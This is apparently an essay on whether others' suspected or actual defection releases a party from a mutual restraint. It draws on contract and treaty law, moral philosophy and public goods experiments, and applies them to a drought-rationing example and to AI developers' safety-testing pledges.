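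Parties to a mutual restraint usually restrain themselves at the same time, which puts them closer to the Foole's position than they may realise. By the fourth week of a drought, the neighbour has kept to his ration for three weeks. If the household now fills its tank because it suspects him, it takes water that he left in the reservoir because he relied on their agreement.

Hobbes also saw a problem with letting people judge their own suspicions, because no one is "a fit arbitrator in his own cause", and if one party may be the judge, so may the other. He therefore held that people in a dispute should submit to an arbitrator.

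### Demanding assurance

Commercial law has a procedure for cases where one party to a contract suspects, but is not certain, that the other will not perform. It developed from the doctrine of *anticipatory repudiation*, which applies when one party makes clear, before its performance is due, that it will not perform. In Hochster v De la Tour (1853), an English court held that the other party may then treat itself as free from the contract immediately and need not spend money on useless preparations.

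Signs of coming defection are often unclear. Kryla-Cudna (2021), in *Adequate Assurance of Performance Under the UN Convention on Contracts*, explains that a party who ends a contract because it wrongly expects the other side to breach may itself be in breach. But if it waits and the other side does breach, it may have failed in its duty to limit its own losses.

Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US commerce first published in 1952, addresses this dilemma. The section's official comment, reproduced in D.C. Council (1963), discusses a 1920 case in which a seller supplied oils on 30 days' credit, with a 2 per cent discount for payment within ten days. The contract allowed credit only if the buyer's finances satisfied the seller. The buyer had always paid early enough to get the discount, but then missed the ten-day date just as the seller heard false rumours that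 the buyer was in financial trouble.

Under the Code, the seller first needs reasonable grounds for insecurity. It had them here, even though the rumours were false, because the buyer's sudden change of habit justified suspicion. The seller may then demand, in writing, assurance that the buyer will perform. Until that assurance arrives, the seller may suspend any performance for which it has not yet received the agreed return, if doing so is commercially reasonable, according to the New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance*. In this case it could hold back the next delivery of oil.

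The buyer then has a reasonable time, up to 30 days, to provide adequate assurance. This buyer sent a good credit report from its banker and offered to pay on the 30-day terms. According to the comment, the report would have been adequate if the buyer had not changed its habit, but because it had, the seller could also expect either security or a satisfactory explanation. In 1920 the court let the seller refuse credit for any reason that left it dissatisfied, but the Code requires the seller to have reasonable grounds.

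If the buyer doesn't give adequate assurance in time, it has repudiated the contract. The seller can then use its remedies for breach or, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-610*, wait a commercially reasonable time for the buyer to perform. The buyer may still be able to retract its repudiation if the seller has not yet acted on it.

The evidence may come from outside the contract. A buyer of precision parts may have grounds to doubt a seller that is delivering defective parts to other customers with similar needs. A party's record also affects how much assurance it must offer. A promise to do better may be enough from a firm with a good reputation, but a "known corner-cutter" may have to post a guarantee. A party that keeps demanding assurance needs increasingly obvious grounds.

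A party cannot use the procedure to get a better bargain. LexPlug's *Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Co. v. Brookhaven Manor Water Co. Case Brief* describes a ruling that grounds for insecurity must come from objective events after the contract was made, and that demanding new obligations can itself be a repudiation. The comment on section 2-610, also from the D.C. Council (1963), likewise treats it as repudiation when a party will perform only on terms that go beyond the contract.

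If there is a 60 per cent chance that the neighbour will comply, overdrawing without asking him is worth 2.6 to the household. Suppose the household could ask him first, and his answer reliably revealed what he would do. It would then match his choice, getting 4 if he kept to the ration and 2 if he did not, an average of 3.2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the household's payoff by less than 0.6. An unreliable answer would be worth less, which is why a credit report is more useful than a promise.

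### Suspending and ending a contract

The 1980 UN convention on international sales has separate tests for suspending a contract and for ending one. Article 71 lets a party suspend its performance when the other side's conduct, or a serious deficiency in its creditworthiness or capacity, makes it apparent that the other side will leave a substantial part of the contract unperformed. The suspending party must give notice immediately, and must resume performance if the other provides adequate assurance.

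Ending the contract early under Article 72 requires stronger evidence of a worse breach. It must be clear that the other party will commit a fundamental breach, one that would deprive the innocent party of substantially what it was entitled to expect. UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, reports that this requires a very high probability but not complete certainty. Kryla-Cudna cites a German court that required the coming breach to be "obvious to everybody".

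The oil seller would have had more difficulty under the convention. UNCITRAL's *Digest of Case Law on the United Nations Convention on Contracts* (2016) includes an Austrian ruling that insolvency proceedings or a complete stop in payments can show a serious deficiency in creditworthiness, but slow payment cannot. A party that relies on such a deficiency must also prove that it arose after the contract. This is close to Hobbes's requirement of a new fact. Von Ziegler writes in *The Right of Suspension and Stoppage in Transit (and Notification Thereof)* (2005) that an earlier draft, from 1978, similarly allowed suspension only on grounds that were not known when the parties made the contract.

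The two systems also treat silence differently. In 1980 Canada and Australia proposed letting a party end the contract if it received no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, but the conference rejected the proposal. Some scholars argue that silence makes a breach clear anyway. Kryla-Cudna disagrees, because the convention does not oblige anyone to give assurance, and a party may stay silent because it thinks the suspicion is baseless. She thinks a court should weigh silence with the other evidence. Her objection is strongest when the request was vague. If the household had seen the second pump and asked about it, and the neighbour could have answered by showing his meter, his silence would be fairly strong evidence.

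Suspending without good grounds is itself a breach. In one case a buyer received damages because the seller had stopped deliveries without immediate notice. The suspected breach must also be large enough. A German court did not let a buyer suspend its obligations when only 420 kg of a 22,400 kg delivery failed to conform to the contract. Another denied the right to suspend to a buyer that had already bought replacement goods, because suspension is meant to get the contract performed.

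Self-interest can favour defecting when there is a 40 per cent risk that the other party will defect, while the convention requires a very high probability of breach before a party may end the contract. The two differ partly because the household's calculation leaves out the harm to a neighbour who would have complied. They also differ because a court can award damages to a party who performed and received nothing in return. Like the town's emergency water, damages reduce how confident a party must be that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

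### Breach of treaties and withdrawal from them

States have less protection of this kind, and treaty law restricts when they can be released from their promises. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that a state may lawfully suspend or abandon a treaty after another party materially violates it, but that doctrines limit this right to prevent cycles of breach and counter-breach.

The main rule is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets states respond to a material breach. A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other state may then suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the remaining parties can terminate it only if they all agree, but a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the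 violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret weapons programme might under a disarmament treaty.

An expected breach generally does not justify terminating a treaty unless the other state has repudiated it. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1997 to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia was visibly building works that would let it divert the river on its own territory when Hungary gave notice in May 1992 that it was terminating their treaty. Czechoslovakia diverted the water that October. The court found the diversion unlawful but held that Hungary's notice was premature because no breach had yet occurred, even though Hungary had correctly predicted the diversion.

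Article 60 also has an exception for humanitarian treaties. One party's breach does not release the others from provisions that protect human beings, especially bans on reprisals against protected people. A state may not mistreat prisoners of war even if its enemy has done so, because the prisoners did not commit the breach and the protection exists for their sake.

Many treaties let a state leave without proving a breach. Helfer describes withdrawal clauses as a lawful and public way to end future obligations, often just by giving notice. He criticises international relations theorists for treating cooperation and defection as a state's only options. A state that withdraws is still responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect. Withdrawal is better for the other parties than secret defection, mainly because they learn of it in advance and have time to respond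 or to persuade the state to stay.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the notice had to state what those events were. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and later identified the missile as the 9M729. In December 2018 it declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia denied the violation, saying the missile's range was below 500 km, and displayed its launch canister, but the United States did not accept this as proof. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, citing the missile, and the treaty ended that August.

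This sequence resembles the one in commercial law: a specific accusation, a deadline for an answer, suspension and then termination. The United States was responding to an alleged past violation, not to a forecast. Its NATO allies supported the accusation, but no court tested it, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. President Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles. A government can therefore follow the procedure and give evidence of a breach while having other reasons to leave.

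### Applying the tests to a voluntary pledge

Suppose the developer with the two-month safety tests wanted to meet the standards of contract and treaty law before skipping them. A general belief that rivals are reckless would not be enough, because the developer already held that belief when it made its promise. A leaked schedule that left its rival no time for testing might be enough. The developer would then show the rival this evidence and ask for a specific assurance, such as confirmation from an outside tester. If the rival had shortened its tests by a week, the developer would not be justified in abandoning its own. If the tests protect the public, the rival's breach would not release the developer from any duty it owes to the public, because the public has broken no promise.

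Suspension is harder to apply to safety testing. A seller who holds back oil can deliver it a week later, but a developer who suspends its tests and releases an untested model may be unable to undo the harm. The closest equivalent is to prepare for an early release without releasing the model, just as the household could connect a pump without switching it on.

A voluntary pledge also has no court to enforce it, so a developer that wrongly abandons one may owe no damages. A seller who wrongly suspends deliveries may owe them, which gives it a reason to check its suspicions first. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, points out that states are also unlikely to pay damages for breaking treaties, though he thinks informal sanctions deter them reasonably well. Developers may face such sanctions too, including the loss of their partners' trust.

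Damages also support a defence of breaking contracts that requires no suspicion of the other party. In Morrison's example, a manufacturer has agreed to sell a machine for $100 when a second buyer offers $130. The first buyer would lose $10 if the sale fell through. The manufacturer can pay the first buyer $10, sell to the second and still be $20 better off. This argument for *efficient breach* works because the manufacturer compensates the first buyer, so it does not justify a developer that drops its tests to win customers and compensates nobody for the added danger.

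Many company pledges also involve no promise from rivals in return. If a developer promised the public that it would test its models, and its rivals promised nothing, the rivals have no commitment to repudiate. The developer can ask them for assurance, but they owe it no answer, and it can infer little from their silence. Their conduct also breaches no agreement with the developer that could release it from its own promise.

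Hobbes thinks a bare promise of a future gift creates no obligation, so he might reply that such a pledge never bound the developer. But he makes an exception for a man who offers a prize to the winner of a race. If the man did not want people to take him at his word, Hobbes writes, "he should not have let them run." A developer is in a similar position if its pledge led researchers to join it or legislators to hold back from regulating it. The developer would have to justify its withdrawal to those people, and a rival's misconduct does not show that any of them has broken faith with it.

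## Whether other people's non-compliance cancels a duty

A household or developer that abandons a mutual restraint may argue that it no longer has a duty to observe it. This defence is simpler than any in contract or treaty law.

1. The duty to keep a mutual restraint exists because everyone benefits when people generally keep it.
2. People have generally stopped keeping it, or soon will.
3. The duty has therefore lapsed.

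The conclusion follows only if those benefits are the only basis for the duty. The second premise also combines two claims that need to be considered separately, because a restraint that will collapse next month still produces benefits today.

One act can breach several duties at once. Suppose the town's reservoir also supplies a hospital in the next valley, which has no part in the ration. A household that overdraws takes advantage of neighbours who are saving water, and it may also be breaking a promise to them and endangering the patients. If the neighbours begin to overdraw too, that might cancel the household's duty to them without affecting its duty to the patients. The lapse argument may therefore succeed for duties of fair play but fail for promises, duties to help people in need, or duties not to harm outsiders.

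### Fair play

The lapse argument is strongest for duties of fair play. H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955, and John Rawls developed it in 1964 to explain why people should obey the law. Rawls described a just scheme that benefits everyone in it, but only if all or nearly all of them cooperate. Cooperating involves some sacrifice, and a person can enjoy the benefits without making it. Rawls held that someone who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do their part. A household that waters its lawn while its neighbours let theirs die breaks this duty, because it benefits from their sacrifice without making its own.

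Hart's explanation depends on equal freedom. The course notes *Hart on Natural Rights* explain that he distinguished rights that people create voluntarily, by promising, from rights that arise from mutual restrictions. When neighbours limit their water use to produce a shared good, they give up some freedom. A household that benefits without accepting the limit keeps more freedom than they do, and its duty to accept the limit restores equality. This also explains why the duty can end. If everyone else draws as much water as they like, limiting only one household would create inequality.

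Under Rawls's conditions, the duty does not always arise. In a deadlock, where both parties prefer mutual defection, the scheme benefits neither of them, so neither has a reason of fairness to keep it.

A few defections do not end the duty, however. Suppose ten households that share a reservoir each give up 100 litres a day, and then three start to overdraw. One of the remaining seven still benefits from the 600 litres a day that the other six give up. It has a complaint against the three and might fairly ask the town to fine them, but if it overdrew too, it would also take water from the six, which would be unfair to them. The duty ends only when too few households are saving water for the scheme to work. Rawls's phrase "nearly everyone" doesn't specify how many are needed, which depends on the reservoir.

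Fair play allows people to stop cooperating in response to general defection, but not in anticipation of it. A 1964 reply to Rawls, *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, restates his view as an obligation that begins when someone voluntarily accepts the benefits and lasts as long as they intend to go on accepting them. If the household expects its neighbours to overdraw on Saturday, filling its tank on Friday would be unfair to them, because it is still accepting the benefits of their restraint. But if it has matched their restraint week for week, it has already done its part for the water they saved. If they all do start overdrawing on Saturday, fairness would not require it to go on saving alone.

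### Promises

A promise binds the person who made it because someone else is entitled to rely on it. The duty does not come from the benefits of general compliance, so the first premise of the lapse argument is false for promises. Other people's failures can still matter, depending on what was promised and to whom.

Suppose two neighbouring households promise each other to keep to the water ration. Each would normally understand its promise to depend on the other's performance, so a household that openly abandons the ration cannot complain when its neighbour does the same. Whether the rest of the town complies has little bearing on these promises. If everyone else overdrew while both households kept their word, they would still be bound by their promises to each other. If one household alone cheated, its neighbour would be free of the promise, but fair play would still require the neighbour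 to save water for the sake of everyone else who was complying.

An exchange of promises among ten households is harder to escape. Each household has made a promise to nine others, so if one cheats, the rest are released only from their promises to that household. A household cannot overdraw against one neighbour without overdrawing against all of them, so the release has no practical use unless the ten agreed in advance that the arrangement would end if anyone broke it.

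If a developer has promised the public that it will test its models, a rival's misconduct does not release it from the promise, because the public has broken no promise. The promise depends on the rest of the industry following the developer's example only if the public knew of that condition. The developer might answer that everyone did, which could be true, but its own hope that others would follow is not enough. Had the public known of the condition, it could have trusted the promise less and pressed harder for a law. If the developer accepted credit for an unconditional promise, it cannot fairly add the condition once the promise becomes inconvenient.

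A developer has a better argument for breaking a safety promise if it can show that keeping the promise would now make the public less safe. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it dropped its pledge to pause. The justification then depends on the interests of the people who received the promise, and they have good reason to want someone other than the developer to check the claim.

### Aid to people in need

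Philosophers have discussed non-compliance most fully in connection with duties to help. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska use a version of a case from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and each of the ten adults on the shore could save all of them. A fair division would have each adult save one child, but nine of the adults walk away. The question is how many children the tenth adult must save.

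Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, developed the best-known argument for limiting what a person must do. He treats the duty to promote other people's well-being as a collective one, of which each person owes a fair share, and he argues that others' failure to contribute should not increase that share. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," he writes, in a passage quoted in *Give Till It Hurts*. He states this formally as a "compliance condition", under which what morality demands of someone when others fail to comply should not exceed what it would demand if everyone complied.

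Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack*, asks the same question about rescues, donations to relieve poverty, fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, he emphasises that people who refuse to help are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree blocking the way, so they remain responsible for what they leave undone. According to Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, he thinks that people cannot be forced to do more than their fair share but may still have a humanitarian obligation to do more.

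Neither view supports the lapse argument, because a limit on how much someone must do does not permit her to do less than that. If the tenth adult need only do her fair share, she must still save one child, but the lapse argument would let her leave with the others. Similarly, if some countries exceed their fishing quotas, Murphy and Miller would ask whether the compliant countries must cut their catches further to make up for it. Even if they need not, those countries must still keep within their quotas.

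A person's share may become pointless if others fail to do theirs. Suppose it took all ten adults to rescue even one child. If the other nine refused, the tenth would have no reason to enter the water, but that is because she could achieve nothing alone, not because the others had behaved badly. She would be equally free to stay on the shore if a fallen tree had kept them away.

Many philosophers think that even limiting the tenth adult's duty to her share is too generous to her. A blog post, *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), points out that if compliers should not have to suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should those in need, who would suffer much more. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton 2011) considers two passers-by who could each save one of two drowning children at little sacrifice. If one refuses, Murphy's view implies that the other need not save the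 second child, and Horton reports that Murphy accepts this. On Kugelberg and Stemplowska's milder reading, Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies but would apply to repeated ones.

Stemplowska also argues that no one's share can be fixed permanently. Suppose one adult quickly saves all ten children at no noticeable cost. The other nine clearly have no duty left to save anyone. Stemplowska argues that anyone who explains this by saying the duty has become impossible to fulfil already concedes that what each person owes depends on what others have done. Her example is stronger against a fixed share than against a maximum, since a maximum allows a duty to shrink. She separately objects that anyone who sets a maximum must say when to calculate it. If the adults reach the pond one after another, any moment chosen for dividing up the children will be arbitrary.

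Horton agrees with Murphy that compliers have a complaint, but thinks Murphy understates it. Murphy argues that the extra demand is not unfair in the standard sense, because everyone faces the same requirement. Horton compares the demand to that of a prison warden who offers extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month before handing them over. The warden would be acting unfairly even if he did this to every prisoner. But Horton thinks unfairness has to be weighed against other considerations. It matters little when saving a second child requires almost no sacrifice, and it could be decisive when the extra sacrifice is very large.

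Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that the unfairness lies with the people who refuse to help, not with the moral principle that others must do more. Those who refuse wrong both the people they fail to rescue and the rescuers who must do their work. His example begins in 2013, when a boat carrying migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa and more than 300 people died. Italy then used its navy for a rescue programme that is said to have saved about 200,000 people in a year, but it protested that it should not have to bear the cost alone. The EU's border agency replaced the programme with an operation that critics accused of putting border control before rescue. Italy had a legitimate complaint against the other member states, but the people in the boats suffered when the rescues were cut back.

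*Stepping in for the Polluters* (2011) makes a similar argument about climate change. It concedes that it is unfair for some countries to compensate for others' failure to cut emissions, but argues that they still have a reason to do so because dangerous climate change involves human rights violations. If the critics of Murphy and Miller are right, other people's non-compliance can increase a duty to help, which is the opposite of what the lapse argument claims.

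### Restraint as a disposition

David Gauthier defended conditional compliance on different grounds in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that moral restraint is rational even for people who care only about their own goals. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever best serves her goals in each situation. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, provided this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated, and to defect against the rest. She would overdraw in a town of cheats, but she keeps to the ration with a neighbour she expects to keep to it, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where overdrawing would benefit her more.

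A constrained maximiser gains when other constrained maximisers cooperate with her, which depends on their being able to recognise her. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and is exploited.

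In the first prisoner's dilemma above, the payoffs were 3 for exploiting the other party, 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A constrained maximiser can then expect 1 + rp − (1 − r)q, and a straightforward maximiser can expect 1 + 2rq. The constrained maximiser does better when

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, constraint is the better disposition only when p is more than three times q. With p at 60 per cent and q at 10 per cent, constraint is worth 1.25 and straightforward maximising 1.10. If q rises to 30 per cent, constraint is worth 1.15 and straightforward maximising 1.30. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than eleven times q. Constraint is therefore better only where people can tell reliable partners from unreliable ones fairly well. A party that defects on slight suspicion loses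 some of the benefits of constraint, because it will turn away partners who would have cooperated.

The main objection is that it may be rational to have a disposition but irrational to act on it. Once the neighbour has trusted the household and kept to his ration, the household gets 3 by overdrawing and 2 by keeping to its own. Critics conclude that Gauthier has shown, at most, why people might want to become the kind of people who make choices that leave them worse off. Gauthier answered that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. But people might also benefit from becoming disposed always to carry out their threats, because most others would then give way. If someone refused to give way, it would be hard to believe that carrying out a ruinous threat was rational merely because the disposition had been useful.

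Gauthier's argument also gives a constrained maximiser no reason to consider people who can neither help nor harm her. The hospital patients have nothing to offer a household in return for saving water, so even if the argument succeeds, their protection has to come from some other duty.

### Obligations without grounds for trust

Trust may have moral importance even if Gauthier's theory of rationality is wrong. *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) tried to explain why people in business condone some kinds of deception. Most people would not condemn a woman selling her house for claiming to be in no hurry when she must soon start a job a thousand miles away, but they would condemn her for lying about a serious plumbing fault. Executives and lawyers defended the first kind of deception by saying that an honest negotiator is exposed to less scrupulous ones and has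 no good reason to expect honesty in return.

Dees and Cramton derived a Mutual Trust Principle from such conversations. Under this principle, it is unfair to require people to take significant risks or make significant sacrifices for others if they have no reasonable grounds for trusting that the relevant others would do the same. Dees and Cramton offered it as a description of how many practitioners reason and said they did not wish to promote it. They thought most people were "pragmatists", conditional cooperators who will accept moral limits if they can be reasonably sure that others will too. They thought a few were "opportunists", who exploit others however those others behave, and a few were "moral idealists", who keep to their principles whatever the personal consequences.

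The philosopher Alan Strudler objected that the principle would let a software entrepreneur beat up an unscrupulous competitor to get his trade secrets. In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, Dees and Cramton (1995) replied that society already has reliable protections against violence, so the entrepreneur should call the police. They also restated the principle so that an obligation weakens only if people in that area of life lack reasonable grounds for trust, and if restraint would impose a significant burden that would not exist if they could rely on one another. Failing to obtain a competitor's secrets is not a burden of this kind.

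This limits which losses a developer can attribute to its restraint. Suppose it loses 30 customers to a rival, 10 because the rival's model is better and 20 because the rival skipped its tests and released the model two months earlier. Only the 20 count, because the developer would have lost the other 10 even if the rival had run its tests.

Strudler thought some deception in negotiation was harmless. Dees and Cramton objected that this view relieves people of the pressure to build trust, but their own principle is open to the same objection. If distrust weakens an obligation, anyone who finds the obligation burdensome benefits from leaving the distrust in place. A developer could refuse a rival's offer of mutual inspections and then cite the lack of inspections as its reason for skipping tests.

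In 1991 they had already acknowledged that wary pragmatists could drag each other into worse and worse behaviour, and that opportunists could pose as pragmatists. They proposed adding a principle that people should take modest risks to build trust where it is weak. But they expected pragmatists to find this appealing only if they could reasonably believe that others would do the same, so the principle is least likely to work where trust is weakest. A stricter rule would not excuse anyone who had turned down a reasonable opportunity to create the missing trust.

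They also did not specify who the "relevant others" are. If the term covers only competitors, distrust of a competitor could weaken a duty to customers, who have given no reason for distrust.

### Harm to outsiders

Dees and Cramton's own example suggests why it should not. They argue against the idea that business is a game with its own rules by imagining two people who invent a game of throwing knives from a tenth-floor window onto a busy street. The rules may permit it, but that does not justify throwing knives at pedestrians, and one player's throwing does not give the other permission to throw. The duty protects the pedestrians, whose claim not to be injured never depended on how the players treated each other. The first premise of the lapse argument is therefore false for duties not to harm outsiders.

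Murphy's theory doesn't support the other player either. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that Murphy distinguishes the duty to help, which people hold together, from the duty not to harm, which each person holds individually. The duty not to harm can't be divided into fair shares.

Other people's wrongdoing can even make this duty stricter. Stemplowska points out that it is normally fine to hand a thirsty person a glass of water, but not if you have just seen someone poison it. The same can be true of pollution. Suppose a river can safely absorb 20 units of waste a day and two factories may each discharge 10. If one starts discharging 15, the total will exceed the safe level unless the other cuts its discharge to 5. If the second factory's duty is to avoid contributing to the resulting harm, it may have to make that cut. It would have a strong complaint against the first factory, but not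 against the people who drink from the river.

Safety pledges can contain both kinds of duty. A promise to test a model before release mainly concerns harm, because testing helps prevent the developer's own product from injuring people. A promise to pay for public defences against other companies' models is closer to aid, so the developer can reasonably ask whether it must pay more because its rivals pay nothing. A developer's restraint may achieve little if a rival will cause the same harm anyway, but that is no reason to think the developer's duty not to cause that harm has lapsed.

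The hardest case is one in which keeping the duty ruins the person who keeps it. Suppose that each knife-thrower has staked his house on the game, and that anyone who refuses to throw loses his stake. If only one player refuses, he loses a house he would have kept had the other refused too. The threat of that loss may make us more forgiving if he gives in, but it does not make it permissible to throw a knife at a stranger.

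A company has no right to stay in business by endangering outsiders, even if its collapse would also hurt its employees and customers. It can avoid injuring outsiders by leaving the market. If a product were too expensive to make safely, the company would have to stop selling it even if every competitor were honest. It has the same duty when a competitor's dishonesty is the reason it would fail.

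Almost every product carries some danger, and how much of it a company must remove still depends partly on the size of the risk and the cost of removing it. If the second month of a developer's tests would prevent only a tiny chance of a minor injury, and would bankrupt the company, the developer may be entitled to drop it. One way to check this reasoning is to imagine that the same expense had an innocent cause, such as a rise in the price of electricity. If that rise would not entitle the developer to skip the tests, neither does the rival's cheating.

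The rival's misconduct does affect who should pay. Finley's account of rescue suggests that a rival which skips its tests wrongs both the people it endangers and the careful developer it drives out of business. The careful developer may therefore deserve compensation from the rival or a regulator's protection, but it is not entitled to recover its losses by putting the public at risk.

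## Individuals sharing a scarce good

Suppose the drought town has 100 households, and the reservoir lasts until the rains if at least 80 of them keep to the ration. If fewer do, it runs dry for everyone, including the households that saved water. One household's restraint then decides the outcome only if exactly 79 of the other 99 keep to the ration. If 78 or fewer do, the reservoir runs dry even if this household saves water, and if 80 or more do, it lasts even if this household doesn't.

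If each of the other 99 households complies independently with probability q, the chance that exactly 79 comply is C(99, 79) × q^79 × (1 − q)^20, where C(99, 79) is the number of ways to choose 79 households from 99. Saving water is in the household's interest if this chance, multiplied by the household's loss if the supply fails, is at least as large as what it gives up by saving water.

| Chance that each other household complies | Chance that one household's restraint is decisive | How many times worse than the sacrifice a failed supply must be |
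|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0014% | about 70,000 |
| 70% | 0.87% | about 115 |
| 75% | 5.3% | 19 |
| 80% | 9.9% | 10 |
| 85% | 3.8% | 26 |
| 90% | 0.10% | about 960 |

A household that thinks losing its supply would be 50 times as bad as saving water should keep to the ration if it estimates its neighbours' compliance at between about 72 and 86 per cent, and overdraw if it expects less or more. News that some neighbours plan to cheat is therefore not much of a reason to overdraw without an estimate of how many, and it can even strengthen the household's reason for restraint. If the household's estimate of compliance falls from 90 to 80 per cent, its chance of being decisive rises almost a hundredfold. If the estimate then falls to 70 per cent, that chance drops by more than nine tenths.

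Full compliance is unstable among purely selfish households, because when all 100 comply, any one of them can overdraw without consequence. The only stable outcomes are that exactly 80 comply or that nobody does.

The table assumes that households decide independently, but neighbours hear the same rumours and tend to make the same choice. A household with no idea what the others will do might treat every number of compliers among them, from 0 to 99, as equally likely. Its chance of being decisive would then be 1 per cent.

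A self-interested household also ignores the losses of the other 99. If a household counts those losses equally with its own, the benefit of saving the supply is 100 times as large, and every figure in the last column is divided by 100. At 70 per cent compliance, saving water is then worthwhile even if a failed supply is only slightly worse than the sacrifice. At 60 per cent, a failed supply must still be about 700 times worse, so even a generous household will find saving water futile if compliance is low enough.

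Many shared stocks have no such threshold. Suppose the town uses tankers to send the water it saves to people whose wells have dried up, and each of them needs 50 litres a day. A household that saves 100 litres a day supplies two of them, whether 10 or 90 of its neighbours are saving too. If the tankers serve the worst-off first, each litre matters more when fewer households save, because it goes to someone in greater need. A household that expects others to cheat then has a stronger reason to save.

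### What people do when others contribute

Economists study these choices with *public goods games*, in which each player can keep money or put it into a fund that benefits the whole group. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave 20 tokens to each member of a group of four. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gained. Each player finished with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. A player who cared only about money still did best by keeping everything, whatever the others contributed.

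The 44 students in the experiment first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll determined whose table would count. That player contributed the amount listed in the table for the average the other three had actually given, so every line could affect real payments. The students played only once, so they could not earn a reputation or encourage later cooperation.

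Of the 44 participants, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13 were free riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave. Six raised their contributions up to a point and then reduced them as the others gave still more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias.

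The game was a prisoner's dilemma in monetary payoffs, but for the conditional cooperators it worked more like an assurance game. This helps explain why a household would gladly save water when others do but resent saving it when others cheat. However, the conditional cooperators' tables record responses to what others had actually contributed, so they show a readiness to reciprocate, not a readiness to defect because they expect others to.

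The sample was small, but replications have found the same pattern. Thöni and Volk's *Conditional cooperation* (2018) combined 17 of them, with more than 7,000 observations, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common behavior and free riding was frequent. Critics of the method suspect that confusion explains some of the apparent cooperation, because people give similarly when their groupmates are computers.

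If 30 of the town's 100 households were free riders whatever the others did, at most 70 would keep to the ration, and the supply would fail even if all the conditional cooperators fully trusted each other. Some free riders might comply if they saw that their own supply depended on it, but the town would be unwise to count on that.

### Why contributions decline

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. Players may gradually lose faith in each other, or free riders may bring down everyone's contributions. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) tested both explanations with 140 students, of whom 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders. Besides filling in the table, each student played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and guessed each time how much the others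 would give. Accurate guesses earned a small payment.

Contributions fell in all six sessions. The students' expectations fell too, mainly because they followed what others had given. Each expectation was roughly a weighted average of the student's expectation in the previous round (weight 0.57) and what the others had just given (weight 0.42). When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who formed expectations this way but contributed exactly what they expected others to give, contributions hardly changed over ten rounds. When they used the students' real tables instead, contributions declined much as they had in the laboratory, so pessimism did not start the decline.

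Contributions fell because people gave a little less than they expected others to give. In their tables, the students said they would contribute, on average, about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for every token the others gave. Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. If they start by expecting 8 tokens, they give 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, even though none of them is a free rider. Actual contributions fell more slowly, partly because people revised their expectations gradually and partly because they gave more than they had said they would in their tables.

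A household that saves slightly less than its neighbours, to guard against being exploited, may think of itself as cooperative. But if most households base their savings on the previous week's average and save slightly less, the average keeps falling and the ration fails, even though nobody set out to cheat. Exact matching would prevent this, so a household that wants to be a conditional cooperator needs to save as much as its neighbours do.

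### Mistaken pessimism

Expectations can also be wrong from the start. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 50,339 people in 125 countries. Each was paired with a stranger from the same country and could take either $100 or $70, adjusted for local prices. The researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming only if both took $70, so a person who took $70 when their partner didn't gave up $30 without producing a donation.

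Worldwide, 69 per cent of people chose the smaller, cooperative amount, but people expected only 47 per cent to do so, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (2026), which summarises the team's later article in *Science*. National rates ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to about 92 per cent in the most cooperative countries. People underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but people expected 48 per cent to do so.

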